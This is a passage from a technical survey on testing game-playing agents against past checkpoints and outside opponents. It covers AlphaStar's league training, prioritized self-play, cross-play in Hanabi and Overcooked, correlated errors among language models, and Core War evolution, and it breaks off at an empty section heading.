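Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, where a step is one decision in a training game. Because of the time limits, an exploiter joined the league even if it had found no weakness. Resetting exploiters made them more likely to try a different strategy next time. A main exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games against a current main agent played some of its games against earlier versions of that agent instead, much as the Go attackers trained against early KataGo checkpoints.

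After 44 days, the league held almost 900 players, most of them exploiters. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023), which analyses the league's results, gives the size of the payoff matrix as 888 by 888. Exploiters gave the main agents opponents that their own history would not have produced, whereas a hall of fame from the 1990s would have contained only the best players of each generation. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the finished system, compares exploiters to practice partners who expose a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

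### Choosing past opponents by win rate

An agent that plays only its current self can cycle through the same strategies. Fictitious self-play prevents this by training the agent against all its past versions, each equally often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions converges in theory to a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In practice, the agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

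DeepMind's remedy was prioritized fictitious self-play. If A is the learning agent, the system picks a frozen opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

The sum runs over every candidate C, and f is one of two weighting functions of the win rate x:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first favours the opponents that A finds hardest, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation of the league, squares the term, while *FootsiesGym* takes its square root. The second function favours opponents close to A's own level. Suppose A wins 90% of its games against the first of three opponents, 50% against the second and 20% against the third:

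| A's win rate | Uniform | f_hard, p = ½ | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 37% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 47% | 71% | 32% |

AlphaStar used f_hard by default. An agent trained this way cannot make up for a bad matchup by winning more easily elsewhere, so training improves its worst results rather than its average. The agent also keeps facing rare but effective counter-strategies, which would seldom appear in a uniform mixture of hundreds of players. The main exploiters and any struggling main agents used f_var, because an agent learns little from opponents that always beat it.

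The choice of opponents responds to a regression far faster than OpenAI Five's quality scores did. If A's win rate against the first opponent falls from 90% to 40%, that opponent's share of the games under f_hard with p = 2 rises from 1% to 29%.

If A wins every game against an opponent, f_hard gives that opponent a weight of zero. The two then stop meeting in these games, so a developer can't tell from them whether A later forgets how to beat that opponent. A developer who uses this rule therefore has to keep testing against opponents the model seems to have mastered. DeepMind had separate computers play extra evaluation games to keep the estimated win rates up to date.

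### Games reserved for forgotten players

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players, chosen by the prioritized rule. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, meaning past main agents that the current one could no longer beat. If there were no forgotten players or strong exploiters, main agents spent these games on self-play.

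DI-engine's code is one implementation of this rule. If the main agent wins less than 30% of its games against any past main exploiter, the code draws an opponent from the past main exploiters, favouring the hardest. Otherwise, if the agent wins less than 70% of its games against any of its own past versions, the code draws an opponent from those versions.

The second check also flags versions that the agent has not forgotten how to beat. Suppose its win rates against four past versions, from oldest to newest, are 95%, 60%, 80% and 55%. The 55% is expected, because the newest frozen version is nearly as strong as the current agent. The 60% may be a sign of forgetting, because the agent does better against the version that came next. With squared weights, half of the reserved games would still go to the newest version. DI-engine's code has a step that would exclude the newest version in this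 case, but its developers have disabled that step.

When a tester looks for regressions, a low win rate against a recent version may mean only that the model has changed little since then. The tester has better evidence of a regression if an older version is harder to beat than a newer one, or if an earlier version did better than the current one against the same opponent.

### Why self-play scored well and still forgot

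Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting in a simplified experiment. At each point in training, they found the current agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions:

m(n) = the minimum of P[version n beats version i] over all i < n

They then averaged this minimum over the run. In the earlier example with versions A to D, the minimum is 60% for B, 65% for C and 45% for D, for an average of 57%. The researchers compared four ways of choosing training opponents and also gave each resulting agent an Elo rating:

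| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by the prioritized rule | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by plain self-play typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its own earlier versions, although its Elo rating was only 21 points below that of the agent trained with the mixture. A 21-point gap means less under the paper's rating formula, which has e (about 2.72) where the standard Elo formula has 10. If that formula applies here, the lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%.

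The two measures use different opponents. The ratings came from 11,000 games per agent against a fixed test pool of 17 specially trained agents and 40 early players from the full league. None of these was an earlier version of the agent under test. The rating also combines results against the whole pool, whereas the minimum depends on a single opponent. If an agent's win rate against one of 57 opponents drops by 40 percentage points, its average drops by only 0.7 points.

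Plain self-play probably rated so highly because every game was against an equally strong opponent, which is good practice for general skills such as controlling units in battle. An agent that trains against all its earlier versions forgets less but improves more slowly.

The minimum win rate does not measure strength. An agent that had stopped learning would win about 50% of its games against its recent copies, which is better than plain self-play's 46%. The minimum also tends to fall as a tester adds opponents or plays fewer games against each. If an agent's true win rate were 70% against each of 50 past versions and the tester played 100 games against each, the lowest result would typically be about 60% by chance alone. Two minimums are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of versions and games.

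The experiment also left out much of the real league, using one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Training stopped at 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full run. If the researchers froze copies on the full league's schedule, each run had only about five past versions. The gap between 46% and 70% is large enough to suggest that agents trained by plain self-play forgot much more in this setting, but the results do not show how much the finished AlphaStar forgot.

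In the same simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

### The Nash distribution over all players so far

Vinyals and colleagues asked which players in the full league would still be worth using. In a contest where each side secretly picks one player from the league, the Nash distribution is the mix of picks that no player in the league can beat on average. ELF OpenGo's developers used such a mix to rate their versions, but each player's weight, meaning how often the mix picks it, is also informative. The newest player gets all the weight if it beats all the others, so any weight on an old player means the newer ones have failed to replace it.

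The weights in the four-version example change as the developers add versions:

| Versions in the pool | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| A, B, C and D | 29% | 0% | 14% | 57% |

After each of the first two changes, the newest version has all the weight, which looks like steady progress. When D is added, A regains weight after two rounds at zero because A beats D. Against the final mix, A, C and D each score 50%, and B scores 25%. The weight on A would alert a developer to D's regression, even though D has the highest Elo rating.

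A regression affects the weights only if the new version starts losing to an old one. If D beat A in 51% of games, D would get all the weight, even though C had beaten A in 70%. The minimum win rate would still show a decline, from 65% for C to 51% for D. Random error can also shift the weights abruptly when a win rate is close to 50%.

The Nash distribution over AlphaStar's league put most of its weight on recent players throughout training. Main player 40 entered the distribution when the player was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that there was little forgetting or cycling. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of a preliminary version, describes the same pattern in an earlier 14-day league. For that version's matches against professionals, DeepMind drew agents from the Nash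 distribution, so players with weight in it could appear in the games. For the October results, it tested main agents individually, so another version could not make up for an agent's weakness.

The payoff matrix supports the conclusion for main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 contained only main agents. Part of this difference arises because main agents were a minority of the league, but the rates also differ. Assuming about 86 frozen copies of each main agent, a number Tencent researchers later deduced, roughly one in 14,000 trios of main agents formed a cycle, compared with about one in 40 of the other trios. The 70% threshold excludes milder cycles, such as the one among A, C and D.

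Cycles may also be more common at some levels of skill than at others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles. In their account, cycles are rare among weak players, who can improve in ways that help against everyone, then become more common at middle levels of skill and rare again near perfect play. The later analysis of the 888 AlphaStar players broadly supports this. Finding no cycles early in training therefore doesn't mean that none will appear later.

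DeepMind used about 130 million games to analyse the league. That is enough for about 330 games between each pair of players, which gives a standard error of just under 3 percentage points in the win rate when the two are evenly matched.

### Comparing whole leagues

Relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues, compares two groups of players instead of two individuals. Each side chooses the best mix of its own members against the other side, and the measure is the first side's expected win rate:

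RPP = Σ p_i × P_ij × q_j

Here P_ij is the win rate of player i from the first league against player j from the second, p_i and q_j are the chances that each league picks them, and the sum covers all pairs. Suppose leagues X and Y have two players each:

| Wins of | against Y1 | against Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 80% | 30% |
| X2 | 40% | 60% |

If X always picks X1, Y can answer with Y2 and hold X to 30%. If X picks X1 two times in seven and X2 otherwise, it wins 51.4% of games whichever opponent Y chooses. Y can hold X to that rate by picking Y1 three times in seven and Y2 otherwise, so the relative population performance of X is 51.4%. If Y adds a weak third player that loses 95% of its games to both X1 and X2, X's average win rate across all pairings rises from 52.5% to 66.7%, but its relative population performance stays the same because Y does best by never picking the new player. A league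 therefore can't improve its score just because its opponents have kept many poor checkpoints.

In DeepMind's simplified setting, this measure was 6% for a league of main agents alone, 35% when main exploiters were added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Exploiters therefore improved the league as a whole more than one would infer from the main agent's rating.

However, the measure is unsuitable for finding regressions in a single lineage. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding members to a group can never lower its performance against another group, so a league that still contains version A keeps A's skills even if version D has lost them. A developer who plans to release only D needs to look at D's own results.

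### Seventeen strategies kept out of training

The Nash distribution and the payoff matrix measure the main agents against the same players they trained against, and training gave priority to the players that still beat them. If an old player had regained weight in the Nash distribution, the main agents would have played it more often until they could beat it again. The lack of weight on old players is good evidence that this procedure worked, but little evidence of how the main agents would do against strategies that nobody in the league played.

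DeepMind also trained 17 validation agents to serve only as held-out opponents for the league. Each followed one hand-picked strategy, such as an early attack with flying units or a "cannon rush", in which the player builds gun turrets close to the enemy's base at the start of the game. These agents trained without exploiters.

The graph almost certainly shows the share of validation agents that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games, and this share rose steadily. The caption instead defines the measure as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, so the rise would mean that the main agents got worse. That contradicts the axis label ("Validation strategies beaten"), the main text's report that the main agents improved against the validation agents, and the caption's own description of the rise as a sign of robustness.

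This is a coarse measure. With 17 agents, each one counts for about 6 percentage points. A main agent's win rate against one strategy could fall from 95% to 55% without affecting the result. Chance could also decide whether an evenly matched strategy counts as beaten. To find regressions, a tester would need the 17 separate win rates.

The 17 validation agents were also less independent than another developer's agents would have been, because they came from the same team and shared the league's training method. They belonged to the test pool for the simplified experiments. If DeepMind used those experiments to choose the league's design, the agents had already influenced the system they were meant to check.

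Matches against people were a more independent test. On the official server, the final main agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. The agents played under anonymous accounts so opponents could not prepare for them. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

Even so, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the published replays show top-ranked human players easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. One of the validation agents had used a cannon rush, but a single agent represents only one way of playing it. KataGo similarly learned to stop some forms of ring attack but not others.

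### Exploiters that stop finding weaknesses

The main exploiters' performance declined during AlphaStar's training. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit, but the exploiters may instead have become worse at finding the weaknesses that remained. Two later projects at Tencent suggest that this can happen.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the league for Zerg in *TStarBot-X*, using far less computation. Exploiters that restarted from the imitation-trained model could not catch up with the main agent in the time available, and the problem grew as the main agent improved. After five days, nearly all the agents relied on the same five kinds of unit, so more frozen copies would have added few new tests. They found that prioritized sampling let an agent keep surpassing its past versions but did not by itself make it robust or lead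 it to new strategies.

They solved this by starting some exploiters from models that each specialized in one human strategy, and letting others continue from earlier exploiters. After 33 days, the main agent won more than half of its games against almost all of the league's 117 players. It also beat two master-ranked humans, 5–0 and 4–1.

As a side effect of the new league, the main agent for a time built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no sign of aircraft. It had learned to expect a fast air attack after a wall because a strong exploiter in the league was then using that strategy. This habit would look like an improvement in games against that exploiter, but it would waste resources against an opponent who built a wall for some other reason.

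Huang and colleagues compared their system, ROA-Star, with their own copy of AlphaStar's league, giving each ten days of training on the same hardware. In the copy, exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. ROA-Star gave most of its exploiters a particular strategy to follow. Some refined the main agent's most successful strategies, while others practised those it had explored least. The researchers also trained ROA-Star's agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. They then played 100 games between every two players from the combined leagues:

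| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance against the other league | 22% | 78% |

At least one opponent beat the copy 99% of the time, which cannot be seen from the copy's average win rate of 70.2%. Its lowest win rate, 1%, is not comparable with the 71% in DeepMind's experiment, because DeepMind tested agents only against their own past versions, whereas Huang and colleagues included exploiters and players from another league. The copy had also received much less training than the original AlphaStar, so the original may not have had an equally serious weakness.

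After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study replays and change their approach between games. It won most of the early games, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. The final scores were 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. An average over one-off games against players who had never faced it would not have shown this decline.

### Smaller leagues since 2025

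Recent projects have adapted parts of AlphaStar's league for much smaller budgets. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a league for the bluffing game Coup that added a frozen copy of the main agent every 50,000 episodes. Each time, the researchers also trained an exploiter from random parameters for another 50,000 episodes, then added it to the league.

Other developers have added variety by also training agents against opponents that aren't their own past versions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated racing agent that faced its own checkpoints in 75% of training iterations, eventually about 55 of them. In the rest, it raced against 20 fixed policies, 16 of which came from four other agents at various stages of training. The researchers included these policies because opponents from self-play tend to race in similar ways.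 The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained against an Elo-rated league, a separate buffer of its past versions and a set of deliberately weak hand-written players. The old versions' mistakes were useful because the program was meant to learn how to exploit flawed opponents.

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) keeps some test opponents out of training. Its agent trained for 8,370 updates against scripted programs and a pool of frozen policies, which gained a new snapshot every 200 updates and used prioritized sampling. The agent faced six other scripted programs only in testing. A good result against these six can't come from practice against them, although they cover only a small part of what an opponent might do.

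## Opponents from other training runs: how far results carry over

Most of the opponent pools described so far came from a single training run, and some were clearly repetitive. Many of Miconi and Channon's evolved champions won and lost against the same opponents, and matches among KataGo's checkpoints were unlikely to expose its trouble with rings. A new version that beats 20 snapshots from one run has therefore passed the equivalent of fewer than 20 independent tests. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar reduction, which occurs because people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers.

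### How many opponents 20 snapshots are worth

Suppose a tester averages a new version's results against n snapshots to estimate how it would do against opponents in general. The effective number of opponents is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the results against two different snapshots. If r is 0, the n snapshots count as n independent opponents, and if r is 1, they count as one. If the results deviate independently from the general average, each with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and n_eff is the number of independent opponents whose average result would have the same variance.

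For 20 snapshots with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2 independent opponents. Adding more snapshots hardly helps:

| Average correlation | 5 snapshots | 20 snapshots | 100 snapshots | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Kohli (2026) applies the same formula to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and points out that the upper limit is 1/r.

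The 0.8 is a hypothetical value. To estimate r, a tester runs many different models against every snapshot, puts the results in a matrix with one column per snapshot, and correlates the columns. The models should be of similar strength. Otherwise, the columns will correlate simply because strong models beat every snapshot and weak ones lose to them all.

The formula assumes that results vary by the same amount against each snapshot and that the tester weights every snapshot equally. It measures only the precision of the average, not whether the pool covers every style of play.

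An average correlation can also hide one valuable opponent. If a pool has 19 identical snapshots and one unrelated to them, the average correlation is 0.9 and the effective number of opponents is 1.1, even though the pool holds two different opponents. Giving the unrelated snapshot half the total weight would raise the effective number to 2. Someone looking for regressions should read that snapshot's result separately, since it may be the only opponent that catches a particular regression.

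Querying one frozen model repeatedly has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one language model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

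### Agents that depend on their training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents rely on the particular partners they trained with. They trained two agents together, each learning from its own rewards, and repeated the run several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run for 100 episodes and recorded each pair's combined points. In the resulting matrix, the diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs from different runs.

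The loss is the fall from the average same-run score S to the average cross-run score C, as a share of S:

loss = (S − C) / S

The main game was laser tag on a grid. Each agent saw 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and two behind, and could fire a beam of light. An agent that hit its opponent twice earned a point and sent the opponent back to a starting square. In "gathering", the agents collected apples instead, and in "pathfind", both agents scored once they had each reached their destinations.

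| Game | Same-run score | Cross-run score | Loss | Loss with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map "small2" | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, map "small3" | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, map "small4" | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The published scores for small3 don't match its published losses. The losses calculated from the scores are 60.7% without the remedy and 13.1% with it, so the pattern still holds. The researchers call the effect joint-policy correlation. It was larger on bigger maps, where the agents could see less of the map, and almost absent in the two games that needed little coordination.

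As a remedy, the researchers trained agents against a pool of opponents. They used ten levels of agents above a random starting level, and each agent practised against a mixture of agents from its own level and below. The system adjusted the mixture according to results but always gave every agent some chance of being picked. On small4, three levels cut the loss to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%, so the last five levels added very little. The pool slightly lowered the same-run score on that map, from 20.15 to 18.72, but nearly tripled the cross-run score, from 5.71 to 15.90.

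A past checkpoint probably shares at least as many habits with the current version as a training partner does, so testing against checkpoints resembles the diagonal of this matrix. A model could do well in that test and still do poorly against opponents from other training runs.

The measure does not work for chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the combined score is the same in every cell. The paper's general version calculates a separate loss for each player, but that loss is an average, so one run's gains can cancel another's losses. In such games, a tester has to compare individual cells, as Miconi and Channon did with their two runs of evolved creatures.

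### Private conventions in Hanabi

Cooperative games can produce a much larger gap. In Hanabi, players build stacks of cards by colour and number, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone else's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Two agents that train together can give these hints a private meaning.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 two-player Hanabi agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. They then ran 10,000 games for every pairing of agents trained with the same method. An agent's self-play score is what it earns with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is what it earns with an agent from a separate run.

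| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so a developer who tested agents only with their own partners would have judged the methods equally good.

The basic agents failed together because their conventions clashed. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents many of these conventions by shuffling the colour names separately for each player during training, so no colour can acquire a secret meaning. The prediction task, in which an agent guesses whether each of its cards is playable, seems to help by tying the agent's play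 to information any partner would have.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play trains every agent to choose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can single out, so agents trained this way score 0.9 together even when they come from separate runs.

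The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with two agents, one that used both additions and an earlier self-play agent. The earlier agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. With people, it averaged 9.15 points, while the agent with both additions averaged 15.75. The earlier agent's score fell by only three points with partners from other seeds but by nearly 12 more with people, so cross-play had revealed only a small part of its dependence on familiar partners.

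Agents can play well with partners from other runs of the same method and still do much worse with other kinds of partners. In three-player Hanabi, agents trained with *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, where they were teamed with agents from separate runs. With a bot trained to imitate human games, they scored only 13.10.

### Whether another seed is different enough

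A separate run of the same code is the easiest source of outside opponents, so it matters how well it substitutes for an agent trained by another team. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this for Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. They varied details that another team might choose differently, such as the learning-rate schedule, the starting parameters and the number of network layers. They kept the 11 of 22 implementations that learned to play well enough, with eight seeds each. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

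For this method and game, a new seed was as demanding a test as a new implementation. But one team wrote all eleven implementations, all using the same algorithm. The result doesn't contradict the Hanabi matches with people, because those people hadn't agreed on an algorithm.

Wolski and colleagues also explain why the number of pairings exaggerates the amount of evidence. Eight runs make 28 pairings, but each run takes part in seven, so one unusual run affects seven results. They therefore calculated their margins of error using each run in only one pairing per implementation. In any pool test across runs, the independent unit is likewise the run, not the match or the snapshot.

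### Old checkpoints as less skilled partners

An experiment with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup, gives a reason to keep several checkpoints per run, although the effective-number formula might suggest keeping only one. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different seeds and froze copies of each before any training, at half its final score and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 frozen copies as partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. Partners from separate runs had different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks block each other, and the checkpoints within each run added different levels of skill.

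The researchers varied the pool and tested each resulting agent with partners that had not taken part in its training. The figures are average deliveries per episode:

| Training partners | With an imitation of human play | With held-out self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 runs, three checkpoints each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 runs, final checkpoints only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
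| 32 runs, three checkpoints each, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| 32 runs, final checkpoints only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Varying the network designs did not make up for the performance lost by removing the early checkpoints. Removing them also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of varied skill from the effect of having more partners. The gain with untrained agents is the least surprising, since a third of the full pool was untrained agents from other seeds.

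In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute episodes, Fictitious Co-Play made more deliveries than every other method, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play as a partner. Early checkpoints again mattered, perhaps partly because people often stood still, which fully trained partners rarely do.

Checkpoints from one run tend to be more redundant the closer together they were saved. Twenty from the last week of training may well have a correlation near 0.8, whereas an early, a middle and a late one can differ a great deal. That difference is useful in Overcooked, where a clumsy partner tests whether a cook can adapt, but less so in chess. Strouse and colleagues warn that games more complex than Overcooked might need far more than 32 runs to represent the possible strategies.

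### Mistakes that language models share

Language models don't seem to form private conventions in the same way. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) had 17 of them play Hanabi and found that a mixed team's score reliably fell between the scores its members earned with copies of themselves. A model from another developer is therefore a workable partner, probably because both models learned from similar human writing. That shared background is less helpful in a test, where the aim is to find opponents with different weaknesses.

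Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement doesn't require a shared flaw, because some wrong options would seem plausible to almost anyone.

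Having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points of agreement on Helm and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 more points. A new version may therefore share more mistakes with a rival's best model than with its own much weaker ancestor. That doesn't necessarily make the ancestor the better opponent, since its mistakes may differ only because more of them are random.

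Accurate models agree more often simply by being right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

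Kohli calculated the effective number directly. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some items were ambiguous enough to make the minority reading defensible, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reported a similar result on a different task, where five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

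Some reported correlations overstate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters working independently would have correlated errors.

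### Does adding other developers' models solve the problem?

Kohli's panel suggests that adding models from other developers to a repetitive pool helps less than one would hope. The two pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

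If the average correlations held in a larger pool, 20 models from one developer would count as about 2.2 independent opponents, and 20 from different developers as about 2.4. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of using different developers' models, because the same-developer pairs were sibling models, not successive snapshots of one run. Twenty snapshots with a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2 opponents, roughly half as many as 20 models from different developers. Five models from different developers would count as about 2.0. These figures come from answers to questions, so they are only a rough guide to how models would behave as opponents.

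Outside models are much better at exposing habits that work only with familiar partners than weaknesses that all the models share. The Hanabi scores show how dramatically such habits can fail with a partner from another run, but matches against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo probably wouldn't have exposed KataGo's trouble with rings. An effective number doesn't capture the risk of shared weaknesses, because it measures how much the opponents resemble each other, not how much they resemble the model under test. Two opponents could be completely uncorrelated with each other and still each share half of that model's blind spots.

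An outside judge has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models and found that these judges overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer, but it also occurred with other developers' models.

Developers can choose outside opponents by how differently they behave rather than by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers compressed in pairs. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together produces a file not much larger than compressing one alone. They corrected this measure for patterns that remained when they scrambled each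 text, then compared it with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their score for shared mistakes is 0 at the level expected by chance, after adjusting for how often other models gave each wrong answer. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. When they instead sorted the pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139.

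The link had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was modest (rank correlation −0.22). A developer could use the method to pick a few outside models from a long list. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance, so the chosen models would be less redundant but not independent.

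## Core War programs: how many past opponents to keep

Opponents from other developers are not always available, so a developer may rely on past versions and has to decide how many to keep. If the pool holds only the latest version, a new one may win with a trick that older versions could have beaten. Keeping every version makes the pool grow each round, so each opponent has less effect on the overall result. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984.

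In Core War, two or more short programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A simulated computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can run many processes at once and loses when all of them have stopped. Because the computer doesn't separate code from data, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with a "bomb", an instruction that halts any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter bombs through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for the enemy before attacking.

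### Evolving a program against its predecessors

The method works in rounds:

1. A run starts with a single warrior, written by a human or a language model.
2. In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) rewrites existing warriors to produce new candidates.
3. Each candidate fights past champions, all in the same memory at once. Its score is the average over 20 battles with random starting positions.
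4. A candidate survives if it is the best so far of its type. The type depends on how many processes it starts and how much memory it uses.
5. The best candidate at the end of the round becomes the new champion. It stays frozen from then on and joins the opponents for later rounds.

Step 4 preserves unusual programs that are still weak but may lead to strong ones. When the researchers kept only the best candidate overall, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

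Each candidate faces the K most recent champions, where K is the history length.

A candidate's score, or fitness, depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it:

fitness of warrior i = Σ (N / T) × A_i / (number of warriors alive)

The sum runs over the T time steps of a battle, up to 80,000. N is the number of warriors at the start, and A_i is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards. In a duel that both warriors survive, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second) and the loser scores 0.5.

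### Why each added opponent counts for less

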